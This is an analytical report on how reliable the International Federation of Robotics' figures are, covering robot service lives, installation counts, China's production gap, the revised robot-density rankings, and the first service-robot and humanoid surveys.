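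Second-hand sales affect the country figures more than the world total. When a German car maker sells an eight-year-old robot to a workshop in Türkiye, the robot stays in Germany's stock until its twelfth year and never enters Türkiye's. The world total counts the robot correctly until then, but becomes too low if the workshop keeps it running longer. This is one way refurbishment could produce the longer lives that the pilot study found.

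Cheap robots have the opposite effect, making the official figure too high. If Müller is right that they last less than five years, a cheap robot installed in 2025 will have stopped working by 2030 but will stay in the official stock until 2037. The IFR's count then includes up to seven years' worth of robots that no longer work. The error starts small because the first cheap robots take up to five years to fail, and it grows as their share of sales rises.

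As a made-up example, suppose that cheap robots with a five-year life made up 3% of installations in 2016, and that their share rose by three percentage points a year to 30% in 2025. Every other robot lasts 12 years. At the end of 2025, the rebuilt 12-year stock of 5.12 million would include about 174,000 robots that had already worn out, an overstatement of 3.5%. The real stock would have grown by 8.0% in 2025 rather than 9.0%. The roughly 670,000 cheap robots sold from 2021 to 2025 would still be working, so most of the error would be yet to come.

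The IFR's estimate could understate the stock of robots while overstating its growth. If the conventional robots in the example last 15 years, as the pilot study suggested, the real stock at the end of 2025 would be about 5.45 million, more than the official figure, and it would have grown by 8.4%.

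## How reliable are the counts of new robots?

All the stock estimates in the previous section use the same installation figures, and an error in those figures stays in the official stock for 12 years. Most known errors put a robot in the wrong year, country or industry, which hardly affects the world total. Uncounted robots are a more serious problem, and Chinese production figures are consistent with many robots being missed.

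### Shipments and sales channels

The IFR uses shipments to count installations, and the resulting error depends on how the supplier sells its robots. When a robot maker sells directly to a factory, the shipment is a good substitute for an installation, because factories rarely store robots or send them abroad. The maker may still not know what the factory uses the robot for, especially if it is an easy-to-program model that the factory sets up itself.

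Robots sold through system integrators are harder to assign to a country and industry. Müller explains that large integrators often agree on a yearly quota with a robot maker and then order through an online system without speaking to a salesperson. Unless that system asks for the final customer's country and industry, the maker has to request them afterwards and can hardly check the answer. An integrator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with its customer may refuse to answer. Integrators also often export the finished systems. When a robot is sold through a retailer, the maker knows little beyond where it shipped the robot, and the retailer may not know the user's industry either. The data are better when robot makers do the integration themselves, because they deal directly with the factory.

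Suppose, for illustration, that every robot starts work three months after shipment and that suppliers spread their shipments evenly over the year. The robots that started work in 2025 would then be a quarter of those shipped in 2024 and three-quarters of those shipped in 2025, or about 588,000 instead of 603,000. The count would be off by only 2.5%, but installations would have grown by 8.5% in 2025 instead of 11%. Any such delay distorts growth most in years when demand changes direction, and it has almost no effect on growth measured over several years.

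By contrast, if a country's integrators export many systems without reporting them, its recorded stock stays too high for as long as the robots remain in the count, and the recorded stock in the customers' countries is too low.

### Breaks in the series

The IFR's sources and rules have changed several times since 1993. The table combines the changes that Müller and Jurkat and colleagues describe.

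| First year affected | What changed | Problem with earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Japan stopped including dedicated machines in its installations | Japanese figures are too high |
| 2004 | The IFR began combining suppliers' and Japanese data for North America | They cover only members of the North American association, A3 |
| 2005 | Suppliers began reporting by country, industry and application | Countries without a robot association depend on a few suppliers |
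| 2011 | The United States, Canada and Mexico got separate figures | "American" figures cover all three countries |
| 2013 | CRIA, the Chinese association, began reporting its members' home installations | They probably miss some Chinese robots |
| 2014 | The IFR began hiding figures based on fewer than four companies | Small industries can seem to drop to zero in 2014 |
| 2018 | CRIA began reporting exports | Other countries' figures may miss Chinese robots |
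| 2024 | Industrial arms in service and medical uses got their own classes | These arms are in the class "other" |

The North American break is easy to overlook because the database still shows a United States series before 2011, although those figures include Canada and Mexico. In 2025 the United States installed almost 38,500 robots, Canada almost 4,000 and Mexico fewer than 5,200, according to the IFR, so the regional total was about 24% above the US figure. If the proportions were similar in 2010, comparing that year's figure with a recent US one would understate the growth factor by about a fifth.

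CRIA reports exports by country and robot type but not by the customer's industry. As Chinese makers sell more abroad, the industry breakdown for the countries that buy from them could get worse unless the makers also report directly to the IFR.

Routine revisions usually matter less than these breaks, although the revision to China's 2017 figure was large. Müller lists no major revisions between the 2024 and 2025 editions.

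### Hidden figures and industry data

Economists often compare industries because some, such as cars, have many robots and others, such as textiles, have few. The IFR's four-company rule affects this comparison in ways that are hard to see in the data.

If fewer than four companies report robots for an industry in a country, the IFR counts those robots in a broader class and shows a zero in the original one. Jurkat and colleagues call these "false" zeros. If the broader class also has fewer than four companies, the robots move up again and may end up in the class "unspecified". For small markets, the IFR publishes the breakdown only for a group of countries, such as Australia and New Zealand together.

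As a made-up example, suppose a country installs 1,000 robots, with 600 in car factories, 300 in electronics, 60 in food and 40 in textiles. Because only three suppliers sell to the food industry and three others to textiles, the database shows 600, 300, zero and zero, and puts the remaining 100 robots under "all other manufacturing branches". An economist might allocate those 100 robots in proportion to the known figures, which would give 667 to cars, 333 to electronics and still none to food or textiles. This fails because the hidden robots are mostly in small industries with few suppliers. If sales are the same the next year except that a fourth supplier sells one robot to a food company, food installations appear to jump from zero to 61.

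Jurkat and colleagues found that, on average between 1993 and 2019, 45.2% of a country's robot stock was unclassified by industry and 27.7% was unclassified by application. Small markets account for much of this. In Western and Northern Europe, which includes Germany and Italy, an average of 27.9% was unclassified by industry. The unclassified shares have fallen sharply everywhere since 2005. But only eight countries, all European, have industry data for the whole period, so any long-run study of industries in China, Japan or the United States has to fill in part of the early years.

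The four-company rule does not apply to regional and world totals, so robots without an industry in the world figures are those whose industry suppliers did not report. They made up 19% of installations in 2021 and 14% in 2024. World figures for an industry should come from the world series, because adding up the country figures would miss the robots hidden under the rule.

The IFR's industries also do not always match those in official statistics on output and employment. The IFR puts makers of plastic bumpers and car windows in the car industry, while the international industry classification puts them in plastics and glass. Dividing the IFR's car robots by official car employment therefore overstates the number of robots per worker. Jurkat and colleagues recommend first using the IFR's detailed classes to move robots that make plastic, rubber and glass parts to their official industries.

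These problems make industry studies less reliable than their sample sizes suggest, since some of the variation between small industries comes from the disclosure rule. Comparisons of cars and electronics with the rest of manufacturing, in large countries and recent years, are more reliable.

### Chinese factories make more robots than the IFR counts worldwide

The Japanese and North American associations' figures are weak checks on the IFR's because the IFR uses them as inputs. For North America, for example, it starts from A3's shipment data and adds Japanese exports to the region and suppliers that A3 does not cover. Agreement between the IFR's figures and an association's would mostly show that the IFR had handled the data correctly.

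China's National Bureau of Statistics separately surveys manufacturers each month. Its *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* reports that Chinese factories made 773,074 industrial robots in 2025, up 28.0%. The IFR counted 354,000 installations in China that year and 603,000 worldwide. On these figures, China made about 170,000 more robots than all the world's factories installed.

Output and installations measure different things, so some gap is normal. One way to judge it is to subtract from the 773,000 robots what the IFR's data and other plausible causes could explain.

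Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 robots in China. The bureau's survey includes foreign-owned factories, so Chinese output also includes some of the 159,000 robots that foreign suppliers sold there. The rest were imports.

Robots exported from China should appear in the IFR's figures for the customer's country. Factories outside China installed 249,000 robots, so the IFR can't have counted more Chinese exports than that. The number it counted must be much lower, because makers in Japan, Europe and elsewhere also sold robots to those factories.

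Some robots stay in the maker's warehouse. Chinese industry as a whole sold 96.4% of its output by value in 2025, and if robot makers sold the same share, about 28,000 robots remained unsold. Robots waiting at an integrator or retailer add little to the gap, because the IFR has usually already counted them as shipments.

The IFR's survey also misses some robot makers. Because CRIA can report only its members' figures, a Chinese maker outside the association is in the data only if it reports to the IFR itself. Müller says the statistics cover almost all suppliers. Jurkat and colleagues repeat an estimate by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo that the statistics cover more than 90% of the world market. If the share is 90%, the 2025 count missed about 67,000 new robots. The estimate dates from 2020, before Chinese makers overtook foreign suppliers in their home market, so coverage could now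 be lower.

| | Robots, 2025 | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Chinese factories | 773,000 | Bureau |
| Installed in China by Chinese suppliers | −195,000 | IFR |
| Installed in China by foreign suppliers, made in China | 0 to −159,000 | Upper limit from the IFR |
| Exported and counted by the IFR abroad | 0 to −249,000 | Upper limit from the IFR |
| Unsold at the maker | −28,000 | Assumes the average for all industry |
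| Sold by suppliers missing from the IFR's data | −67,000 | Assumes 90% coverage, all missing robots Chinese |
| Still unexplained | 75,000 to 483,000 | |

Neither end of the range is realistic. If half of the foreign suppliers' robots came from Chinese plants, and Chinese plants made a fifth of the robots installed abroad, about 350,000 robots would remain unexplained.

A broader definition of "industrial robot" could account for many of the additional robots in the Chinese output data. The bureau's release does not define the term, while the IFR's definition excludes dedicated machines. If Chinese manufacturers report such machines as robots, output will be well above the IFR's figure even if the IFR's data cover every manufacturer. The output data could also include robots that companies build for their own factories, whereas the IFR counts only robots sold on the open market. Finally,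 some robots might be counted twice. The bureau removes duplicates that arise when one company group reports in several regions, but a company that makes robot arms and another that builds complete robots around them might both report the same machine.

Definitions probably explain more of the gap than missing suppliers do. If the 350,000 robots were all ordinary industrial robots that Chinese suppliers had sold in China, the IFR would have missed almost two of every three such robots. But even if only 100,000 of them were uncounted installations in China, the true Chinese total for 2025 would be 28% higher than the IFR's, and the world total 17% higher.

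A constant difference in definition would not explain why the bureau's figure grew so much more than the IFR's. The bureau's 28.0% growth rate implies that output rose by about 169,000 robots in 2025, from about 604,000 in 2024 on the same coverage. The IFR's figure for Chinese suppliers' installations in China rose by only about 25,000, and installations worldwide rose by 61,000. Output of machines that the IFR excludes may be growing faster than output of the robots it includes, or Chinese exports may be replacing robots from other countries. The IFR may also be missing a larger share of Chinese robots each year, in which case its figures understate how fast the world's robot stock is growing. Customs records of China's robot exports would narrow the range most, since exports are the most uncertain row in the table.

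The bureau's series covers only companies with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan from their main business, so it leaves out the smallest robot makers. The set of companies also changes every year, and the bureau calculates growth on coverage that is as consistent as possible, so readers cannot simply check its growth rate against the previous year's published count. The bureau also seems to revise recent months. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in November 2025* gives 673,779 robots for January to November, and adding December's 90,116 produces a sum about 9,200 below the published total for the year.

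The 2026 figures are inconsistent too. China's industrial robot output grew by 29.1% in the first nine months, according to *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (新华网, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. 王 (2026), in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*, gives growth of 26% for October and 32.3% for January to October. Nine months at 29.1% and one at 26% cannot average 32.3%. The two reports' figures for 3D printers are consistent, so the most likely cause is a revision of roughly 20,000 robots to the data for earlier months.

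Chinese factories made about 800,000 robots in the first ten months of 2026, up 32.3%, while the IFR forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide for the whole year. The bureau's monthly data are the earliest sign of changes in Chinese production, but they cannot replace installation counts when estimating a stock. Adding them up would give a much larger stock, based on a definition that nobody outside the bureau can check.

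### What a count of units leaves out

Even accurate counts of new robots treat very different machines as equal. Jurkat and colleagues note that many recently sold robots are smaller and cheaper, which lowers the average price, and that better technology makes a new robot more useful than an older one of the same size. The IFR does not adjust its counts for either change.

The two effects work in opposite directions. If each year's robots could do 3% more work than the previous year's, installations measured in constant quality would have grown by about 8% a year between 2018 and 2025 instead of 5%. If the average robot also became 3% less capable each year because buyers chose smaller models, the effects would cancel out. Price data could separate them, but the IFR's quality-adjusted price index covers only six countries and ends in 2005. Total market values, from which average prices can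 be calculated, are available for five markets. For China, the IFR estimates those values itself.

Unit counts also don't measure working hours. A robot that runs three shifts a day does up to three times the work of the same model on one shift, so a factory can raise its robots' output for years without buying another. This is most likely after a boom, when companies have spare robots. Installations may then be flat while robots do more work.

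The largest omission in money terms is the equipment and software that a robot arm needs to work. The IFR assumes that the arm makes up about a third of the cost of a working system, which also includes software, computers and equipment such as grippers, fences and conveyors. If the price of an arm fell by half and nothing else changed, the system would cost only about 17% less, so installations may rise less than the fall in arm prices suggests. An economist who values robot capital at the price of the arms alone leaves out about two-thirds of what factories spent.

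## How do countries compare in robots per worker, and why was China's figure revised?

Errors in both robot counts and labour statistics affect robot density. Employment figures add little error for most countries, but they made China's published density more than three times too high until the IFR revised it in April 2026.

### The 2025 ranking

South Korea had 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, according to IFR's release of 12 November 2026. China, which has by far the most robots, ranked 19th in density. The table compares the 2025 densities with the 2024 densities that IFR published in April 2026, after China's figure was revised. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), a Swedish trade article, supplies the figures for Sweden and Denmark, and Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* supplies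 those for Slovenia and Italy.

| | Rank in 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 1,220 | 1,066 | −13% |
| Singapore | 2 | 818 | 873 | +7% |
| Germany | 3 | 449 | 469 | +4% |
| Japan | 4 | 446 | 452 | +1% |
| Sweden | 5 | 377 | 392 | +4% |
| Denmark | 6 | 329 | 352 | +7% |
| Slovenia | 7 | 315 | 340 | +8% |
| United States | 8 | 307 | 323 | +5% |
| Italy | 13 | 237 | 246 | +4% |
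| European Union | – | 231 | 240 | +4% |
| North America | – | 204 | 214 | +5% |
| China | 19 | 166 | 193 | +16% |
| Asia | – | 131 | 144 | +10% |
| World | – | 132 | 152 | +15% |

A country with few robots can still have a high density if it has few manufacturing workers. Singapore had fewer than 40,000 robots at the end of 2024, about 2% of China's number, but only about half a million manufacturing workers. Density also depends on the mix of industries. South Korea specialises in electronics and cars, the two industries that buy the most robots. A country whose factories mostly sew clothes or pack food would rank low even if every factory owned all the robots it could profitably use.

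A country can also use many robots without being good at making them. A report by the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, a government think tank, ranked South Korea first for robot use but last of six countries for the competitiveness of its industrial robot makers, according to 김 in *로봇 강국 한국의 민낯…보급은 세계 1위, 산업 경쟁력은 최하위*.

### The workforce behind China's old figure

In November 2024, IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, up from 402 the year before. Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, said China had achieved this despite "a huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people". Müller's 2025 edition reported a density of 567 for 2024, 26% above Germany's and 85% above the United States'.

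The Substack post by ameliakmichael identified the problem by working backwards from the published figures. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers implies 37 million manufacturing workers. The only official count of about that size was the 35.8 million workers in "urban non-private units" in China's statistical yearbook. That category leaves out private companies and rural ones, and the post describes it as a leftover from the planned economy. China's economic census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees across all types of employer, plus 18 million self-employed people.

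The old density therefore counted robots in private companies but not the people working there. The post instead divided the 2023 stock by 105 million workers, which gave a density of 167.

The 2024 figure supports this explanation more strongly than the 2023 figure the post examined. JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries* lists 2,027,190 robots in China at the end of 2024. Dividing that by the yearbook's 35,778,000 workers gives 566.6 per 10,000, which rounds to the published 567. The IFR apparently divided the 2024 stock by the previous year's narrow employment count.

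In April 2026, the IFR restated China's 2024 density as 166, which moved the country from third place to 22nd. It attributed the change to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and in November it named the economic census as the source. Neither release describes the earlier figures as an error. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International, who welcomed the correction and said it would change how people see China as a robot power. Jeff Burnstein, president of the North American association A3, expected China to rise quickly from its lower rank. If density kept growing at its 2025 rates of 16% in China and 5% in the United States, China would pass the United States in about five years.

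The restated 166 is almost the same as the post's 167, but this is partly a coincidence. The post's figure is for 2023 and leaves out the self-employed. The IFR's is for 2024 and implies a workforce of about 122 million, close to the census count of 123 million that includes them. If the IFR does count China's self-employed, the comparison with the United States is still slightly uneven, because the IFR's implied US workforce matches the American payroll survey, which leaves them out. With a workforce of 105 million, China's density would have been 193 in 2024 and about 224 in 2025. The 2025 figure would be above France's (197) but still well below that of the United States.

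### How much of the world revision came from China

The world average for 2024 fell from 177 to 132 in the same revision. The number of robots had not changed, so the IFR must have added workers to the denominator. Dividing the robot stock by each density gives the old and new worker counts, and the difference between them is the number of workers added.

| End of 2024 | Robots | Old density | Implied workers | New density | Implied workers |
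|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,027,190 | 567 | 35.8 million | 166 | 122.1 million |
| World outside China | 2,636,508 | 116 | 227.7 million | 114 | 231.2 million |
| World | 4,663,698 | 177 | 263.5 million | 132 | 353.3 million |

The world's implied workforce grew by about 90 million and China's by about 86 million, so China accounts for roughly 96% of the increase. Because the published densities are rounded, the true share could be from 94% to 99%. Changing only China's workforce would have lowered the world average from 177 to 133, one point above the published figure.

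The figures for Asia are consistent with China's revision. *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025) gave an Asian density of 204 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024, which the IFR cut to 131. With 3.2 million robots in the region, the lower density implies about 88 million more workers, nearly the same as the increase for China alone.

Before the revision, Chinese factories appeared to have about five times as many robots per worker as factories in the rest of the world. In the revised figures, the ratio is about 1.5.

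### South Korea's fall

South Korea's density dropped from 1,220 to 1,066 even though its factories installed about 30,000 robots that year, roughly as many as in other recent years. The November release doesn't explain the fall. The same arithmetic, using JARA's stocks, suggests that the fall came from the employment figure for 2024. The Korean broadcaster SBS reported the densities for 2022 and 2023 in *한국 제조업 '로봇 밀도' 세계 1위…직원 10명당 1대*. The 2025 stock is an estimate that assumes about 20,000 old robots left the count, as in 2024.

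| South Korea | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 374,790 | 380,698 | 391,870 | about 400,000 |
| Published density | 1,012 | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Implied workers | 3.70 million | 3.76 million | 3.21 million | 3.75 million |

The IFR probably used a preliminary or narrower employment figure for South Korea in 2024 and then replaced it. Otherwise, the country would have had to lose 550,000 manufacturing workers that year, about one in seven, and regain nearly all of them in 2025. With 3.76 million workers, the 2024 density would have been about 1,042, and the series would have risen gradually from 1,012 to 1,066.

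The IFR kept South Korea's figure at 1,220 in its April release, even though it was revising China's at the time. It said South Korea's density had grown by 7% a year since 2019. With the lower 2024 figure, average growth would be about 4% a year.

### A world average that grew faster than its regions

World density rose by 15% in 2025, from 132 to 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, although the stock rose by only 9%. If both densities are right, the world's manufacturing workforce fell from about 353 million to 334 million in one year. A fall that large would have been hard to miss, so at least one of the densities is probably wrong.

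China cannot explain the difference. Its stock was about 2.35 million at the end of 2025, so a density of 193 implies almost the same workforce as the year before. South Korea's correction works in the opposite direction because it adds workers. The regional figures are even harder to reconcile with the world figure. Density rose by 4% in the European Union, 5% in North America and 10% in Asia, all less than the rise in the world average. The world average could have risen faster than all three if the rest of the world changed a great deal or if many workers in places with few robots dropped out of the calculation.

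The IFR gives no reason for the 15% rise. The most likely cause is that it revised the employment data, or changed which countries it includes, between April and November. If the 2024 average had used the same workforce as the 2025 average, it would have been about 140 instead of 132, and robot density would have grown at about the same rate as the robot stock.

Comparisons over five years can have the same problem. The IFR reports that Asian density rose by 47% between 2020 and 2025. But by JARA's figures, Asia's robot stock had already grown by two-thirds by the end of 2024, and China alone added more than 300,000 robots in 2025. For the density figure to be right, Asia's manufacturing workforce must have grown by about a quarter, or some 50 million people, while China's stayed almost the same. A change in coverage is again the more plausible explanation.

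The IFR says China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, almost exactly as much as its robot stock. The federation has therefore assumed a nearly constant workforce of about 122 million, and the restated density series adds little information to the stock figures.

The English newswire text of the November release, IFR (2026), lost its percent signs, so China's density appeared to have "increased by 147". A reader could take that as 147 robots per 10,000 workers, which would put the 2020 density at 46 instead of 78. The German text, IFR's *Roboterdichte*, and the version on the IFR's website both have the percent signs.

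### Using density in a growth model

Robot density is useful for comparing countries at a single date, provided that their employment figures cover the same kinds of workers, but it is a poor measure of change over time. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put the world average at a record 162 in 2023, and the federation also called the 152 for 2025 a record. Together, these figures imply a 6% fall over two years, although the number of robots in use rose by almost a fifth.

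Growth rates in robot density can still be roughly right when the workforce figure is wrong, provided the error stays constant. The 2024 release reported that average robot density rose from 74 in 2016 to 162 in 2023. Adding 86 million missing Chinese workers to both years would lower these densities to about 55 and 122, but the average would still have more than doubled. Changing the workforce figure partway through a series, as the IFR did between editions, distorts the growth rate.

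To set a limit on growth, forecasters sometimes assume that countries will converge on the robot density of a highly automated one. This limit depends on accurate employment data. In early 2026, a modeller who took Germany's 449 as the saturation level would have concluded that China, at 567, had already passed it. After the April revision, the same assumption would have given China a limit of about 5.5 million robots, which was 2.7 times its stock at the time and more than the number in use worldwide. A limit based on South Korea would also have changed, because the South Korean figure fell by 13% in the next edition.

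Modellers can avoid much of this by dividing the robot stock by their own employment series, defined the same way in every year and country. To estimate a saturation level, it would also help to compare industries separately, since car factories in China and Germany are more alike than the two countries' manufacturing sectors as a whole.

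## What is known about the number of service and humanoid robots?

Robot density and operational stock cover only industrial robots. The IFR counts service robots, such as hospital delivery robots, in a separate survey, and in 2026 it added one for humanoids. Both surveys are a much weaker basis for a growth model than the industrial data, because the IFR publishes yearly sales from them but no operational stock, and the sales cover only a sample of suppliers.

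### Sales in 2024 and 2025

The IFR groups service robots by who can operate them. Professional service robots, such as floor cleaners for airports, need a trained operator, while anyone can use a consumer robot. The 2024 edition moved medical robots from the professional group to a separate category. The 2025 figures below come from IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The 2024 figures come from its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), the summary of the service-robot volume, and *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*.

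| | Sold in 2024 | Growth | Sold in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional service robots | over 199,000 | +9% | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| of which transport and logistics | 102,900 | +14% | 117,500 | +21% |
| Medical robots | almost 16,700 | +91% | – | +19% |
| of which surgical | – | +41% | 8,400 | +57% |
| Consumer robots | 20.1 million | +11% | 34.2 million | +37% |

Sales of professional service robots in 2025 were about two-fifths of that year's industrial robot installations. Nearly half of the service robots sold were for carrying goods, mostly in warehouses, factories and other places closed to the public. Hospitality robots, which mainly guide visitors and give information, ranked second and cleaning robots third, as in the year before. In 2024, sales of hospitality robots fell by 11% to about 42,000, sales of cleaning robots rose by 34% to about 25,000, and sales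 of agricultural robots fell by 6% to almost 19,500.

Surgical robots accounted for almost all the growth in medical robot sales. If medical sales grew by 19% from about 16,700, they rose by about 3,200 robots, of which about 3,050 were surgical.

Suppliers sold almost seven times as many consumer robots in 2025 as there are industrial robots in use worldwide. In 2024, 97% of consumer robots sold were for domestic tasks such as vacuuming and lawn mowing, while the IFR registered only 536 robots for care at home. Any total that combines consumer robots with other types therefore mostly counts household appliances.

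The IFR does not count military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles or, with few exceptions, drones. It also excludes vehicles that follow a marked path through a factory, because they cannot choose their own route. But it includes some remote-controlled machines, for example in firefighting and surgery, where the law may forbid autonomy or the task may need little of it.

### Who answers the survey

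For the 2025 edition, the IFR invited all 944 service robot producers it knew of to report their sales. Participation is voluntary, and companies that reply receive the statistics free. National associations, including those of Japan and China, pass on some data, and IFR staff search annual reports and other public sources for more.

According to Müller, who co-edits the service-robot volume, the data covered 294 companies, 51 of which had not sold anything yet. The published sales for 2024 therefore came from 243 companies, about a quarter of the known producers. The number was 45 for consumer robots and 35 for medical robots.

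The IFR does not scale these results up to the whole industry, and Müller describes them as a minimum level of sales. Dividing by the share of companies covered would not give a usable total, because many of the missing producers are still developing their first product, and large listed companies are easier to find through desktop research than small private ones. The quarter of producers with recorded sales may well account for much more than a quarter of the robots, but nobody has published an estimate of their actual share, comparable to the 90% that researchers use for industrial robots.

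The sample also changes every year. According to IFR, it had 298 suppliers in the 2024 edition, 294 in the 2025 edition and 238 in the 2026 edition. Reported professional sales reached a record in 2025 although the sample was about a fifth smaller than in the previous edition.

IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* reports that 162,284 of the 205,000 professional service robots sold in 2023 "came from" the Asia-Pacific region, 33,918 from Europe and 8,927 from the Americas. This wording means the split appears to follow the supplier's location, not the place of use. If so, the figures can show where the industry is, but they cannot be used to calculate a service-robot equivalent of robot density.

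### Growth rates and published totals disagree

The IFR's growth rates compare two years within the same survey round. In the 2025 round, for example, it asked suppliers for their sales in both 2023 and 2024. Each rate therefore covers roughly the same companies in both years, while totals from different editions come from different sets of companies. The IFR strongly discourages readers from combining several editions into a time series.

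Dividing a year's sales by one plus the published growth rate gives the previous year's sales in the new sample. Readers can check the size of the problem by comparing this result with the figure the IFR published a year earlier. IFR's *Staff Shortage Boosts Service Robots* (2023) reports total sales of 158,000 robots in 2022, up 48%.

| | Sales | Published growth | Previous year, implied by growth | Previous year, as first published |
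|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, 2023 | 205,000 | +30% | 158,000 | 158,000 |
| Professional, 2024 | 199,000 | +9% | 183,000 | 205,000 |
| Professional, 2025 | almost 250,000 | +24% | 201,000 | 199,000 |
| Transport and logistics, 2025 | 117,500 | +21% | 97,000 | 102,900 |
| Consumer, 2025 | 34.2 million | +37% | 25.0 million | 20.1 million |

Headline totals for different years are not directly comparable because the sample changed. The totals for 2023 and 2024 imply that sales of professional robots fell by 3%, while the IFR reports growth of 9%. For consumer robots, the totals imply growth of 70% in 2025 instead of 37%. The change in the sample added nearly five million consumer robots to the 2024 figure, about as many as all the industrial robots in the world.

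The agreement in the first row is partly coincidence, because the 2022 total probably includes medical robots and the base for the 2023 growth rate probably does not.

Even the matched growth rates can be biased, because a supplier that has closed is unlikely to answer a survey. Suppose 100 suppliers each sold 100 robots in 2024. Ten then went bankrupt, and the other 90 each sold 120 robots in 2025. True sales rose from 10,000 to 10,800, or 8%. If the bankrupt companies don't reply, the survey covers only the other 90, whose sales rose from 9,000 to 10,800, or 20%. Nobody knows how large this effect is in the IFR's data, but it could matter in an industry where most producers are small and takeovers are frequent.

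Sales in small categories can change even more. Sales of inspection and maintenance robots rose by 2,476% in 2024, to almost 2,800, so the sample had only about 110 in 2023. Sales of robots for medical diagnostics and laboratories rose by 610%. One or two suppliers can produce changes of this size by launching a product or winning a large order.

### A rental fleet but no stock

Estimating the operational stock of service robots would require a service life for each type, because hospital delivery robots, milking robots and robot vacuum cleaners probably have very different lifespans.

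As a rough guide to scale, the published sales totals for 2022 to 2025 add up to about 810,000 professional service robots, compared with 2.24 million industrial robots over the same four years. Each total is a minimum, so suppliers probably sold more than that, but some of the robots will already be out of use. Adding the totals goes against the IFR's advice about combining editions. The sum is a reasonable lower limit on sales but a poor measure of growth.

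The closest figure to a stock is the count of rented robots. Under "robots-as-a-service" contracts, the supplier keeps ownership and the customer pays for use. The IFR counts the robots available for service at one point in time, as it does for the operational stock. The rented fleet of professional robots grew by 31% in 2024 to more than 24,500.

The rental fleet is a stock and the year's 199,000 sales are a flow, so sales are easier to compare with the fleet's growth than with its size. The fleet grew 31%, from about 18,700 to 24,500, so suppliers added at least 5,800 rental robots, and more if they also replaced old ones. Sales alone therefore understated new deployments in 2024 by at least about 3%.

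That gap will widen if customers keep switching from buying to renting. The IFR reports that renting is already the main way customers get transport and logistics robots in the United States. American sales figures could fall while the number of working robots rises.

### Robots that appear in two statistics

Adding 603,000 industrial robots to 250,000 professional service robots counts some machines twice, including warehouse robots with arms, which the IFR splits between the two statistics. If, for illustration, 5% of the transport robots sold in 2025 had an arm, the overlap would be about 5,900 machines, or 0.7% of the combined total. The IFR now also asks industrial suppliers how many of these mobile manipulators they sell, so it may be able to measure the overlap directly.

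Industrial arms in service jobs create another overlap between the two sets of statistics. An arm that mixes drinks in a café or handles samples in a medical laboratory belongs in the service statistics because of its task, but the IFR's committee of robot suppliers decided to keep every robot with the mechanics of an industrial arm in the industrial statistics too. Suppliers are therefore supposed to report these arms to both surveys. Since 2024, the industrial data have had separate classes for them, so users of the detailed database can see how many there are and subtract them.

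In practice the overlap is probably incomplete. A start-up that buys an arm from a robot maker and turns it into a drinks kiosk counts as a system integrator, not a robot producer, and the IFR does not survey it for the service statistics. The kiosk appears in those statistics only if the arm's maker knows what the customer built and reports it.

### The first count of humanoids

The IFR began collecting figures on humanoid robots in early 2026 and asked suppliers to report by 9 March. Its supplier form, the *Humanoid Robot Survey*, defines a humanoid as a robot that looks like a person and can work in places built for people without changes to those places. It must have a human-like torso, arms, and human-like perception such as sight or touch. It must also move on legs or wheels and operate autonomously, without remote control.

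Suppliers report robots up to 140 cm tall separately from taller ones. They are supposed to count robots that have started productive work at a customer's site, or shipments if they don't have that information.

About 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 cm were sold worldwide in 2025, equal to 1.2% of the number of industrial robots installed that year. *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that this count excludes consumer and military humanoids. The count also relies on reports from suppliers and national associations, so, like the other service figures, it is probably a minimum.

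The IFR's release describes these robots as intended for commercial and professional uses "beyond R&D and entertainment". But Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many were not doing productive work, and that research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate data for improving AI models. The two accounts can be reconciled if the release refers to the uses the makers designed the robots for. In that case, the 7,000 would include many robots that had been shipped but had not begun productive work.

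Autonomy raises a similar question. The form excludes teleoperated robots, which a person controls from a distance, but the IFR says most current applications are specialised and often require human teleoperation. One supplier could reasonably report a robot that works alone on some tasks and needs an operator for others, while another could leave it out, so the total would depend on how suppliers read the form.

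Factories, where the IFR's data are otherwise strongest, had very few humanoids. Bieller said that carmakers, among the first to adopt them, were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. A hundred pilots with 20 robots each would total only 2,000.

It is also unclear from the release whether the 7,000 humanoids are included in the 250,000 professional robots. If they all were, and no humanoids were sold in 2024, they would account for about a seventh of the increase in professional robot sales.

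### Why shipment estimates and company statements differ

Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to the Reuters report. The 2026 forecast is about 13 times the IFR's count for 2025. Some of that gap is forecast growth, but some probably comes from what each number includes, since a thirteenfold increase in one year would be extraordinary. The IFR's headline count excludes humanoids of 140 cm or less and those sold to households, which a shipment forecast may include.

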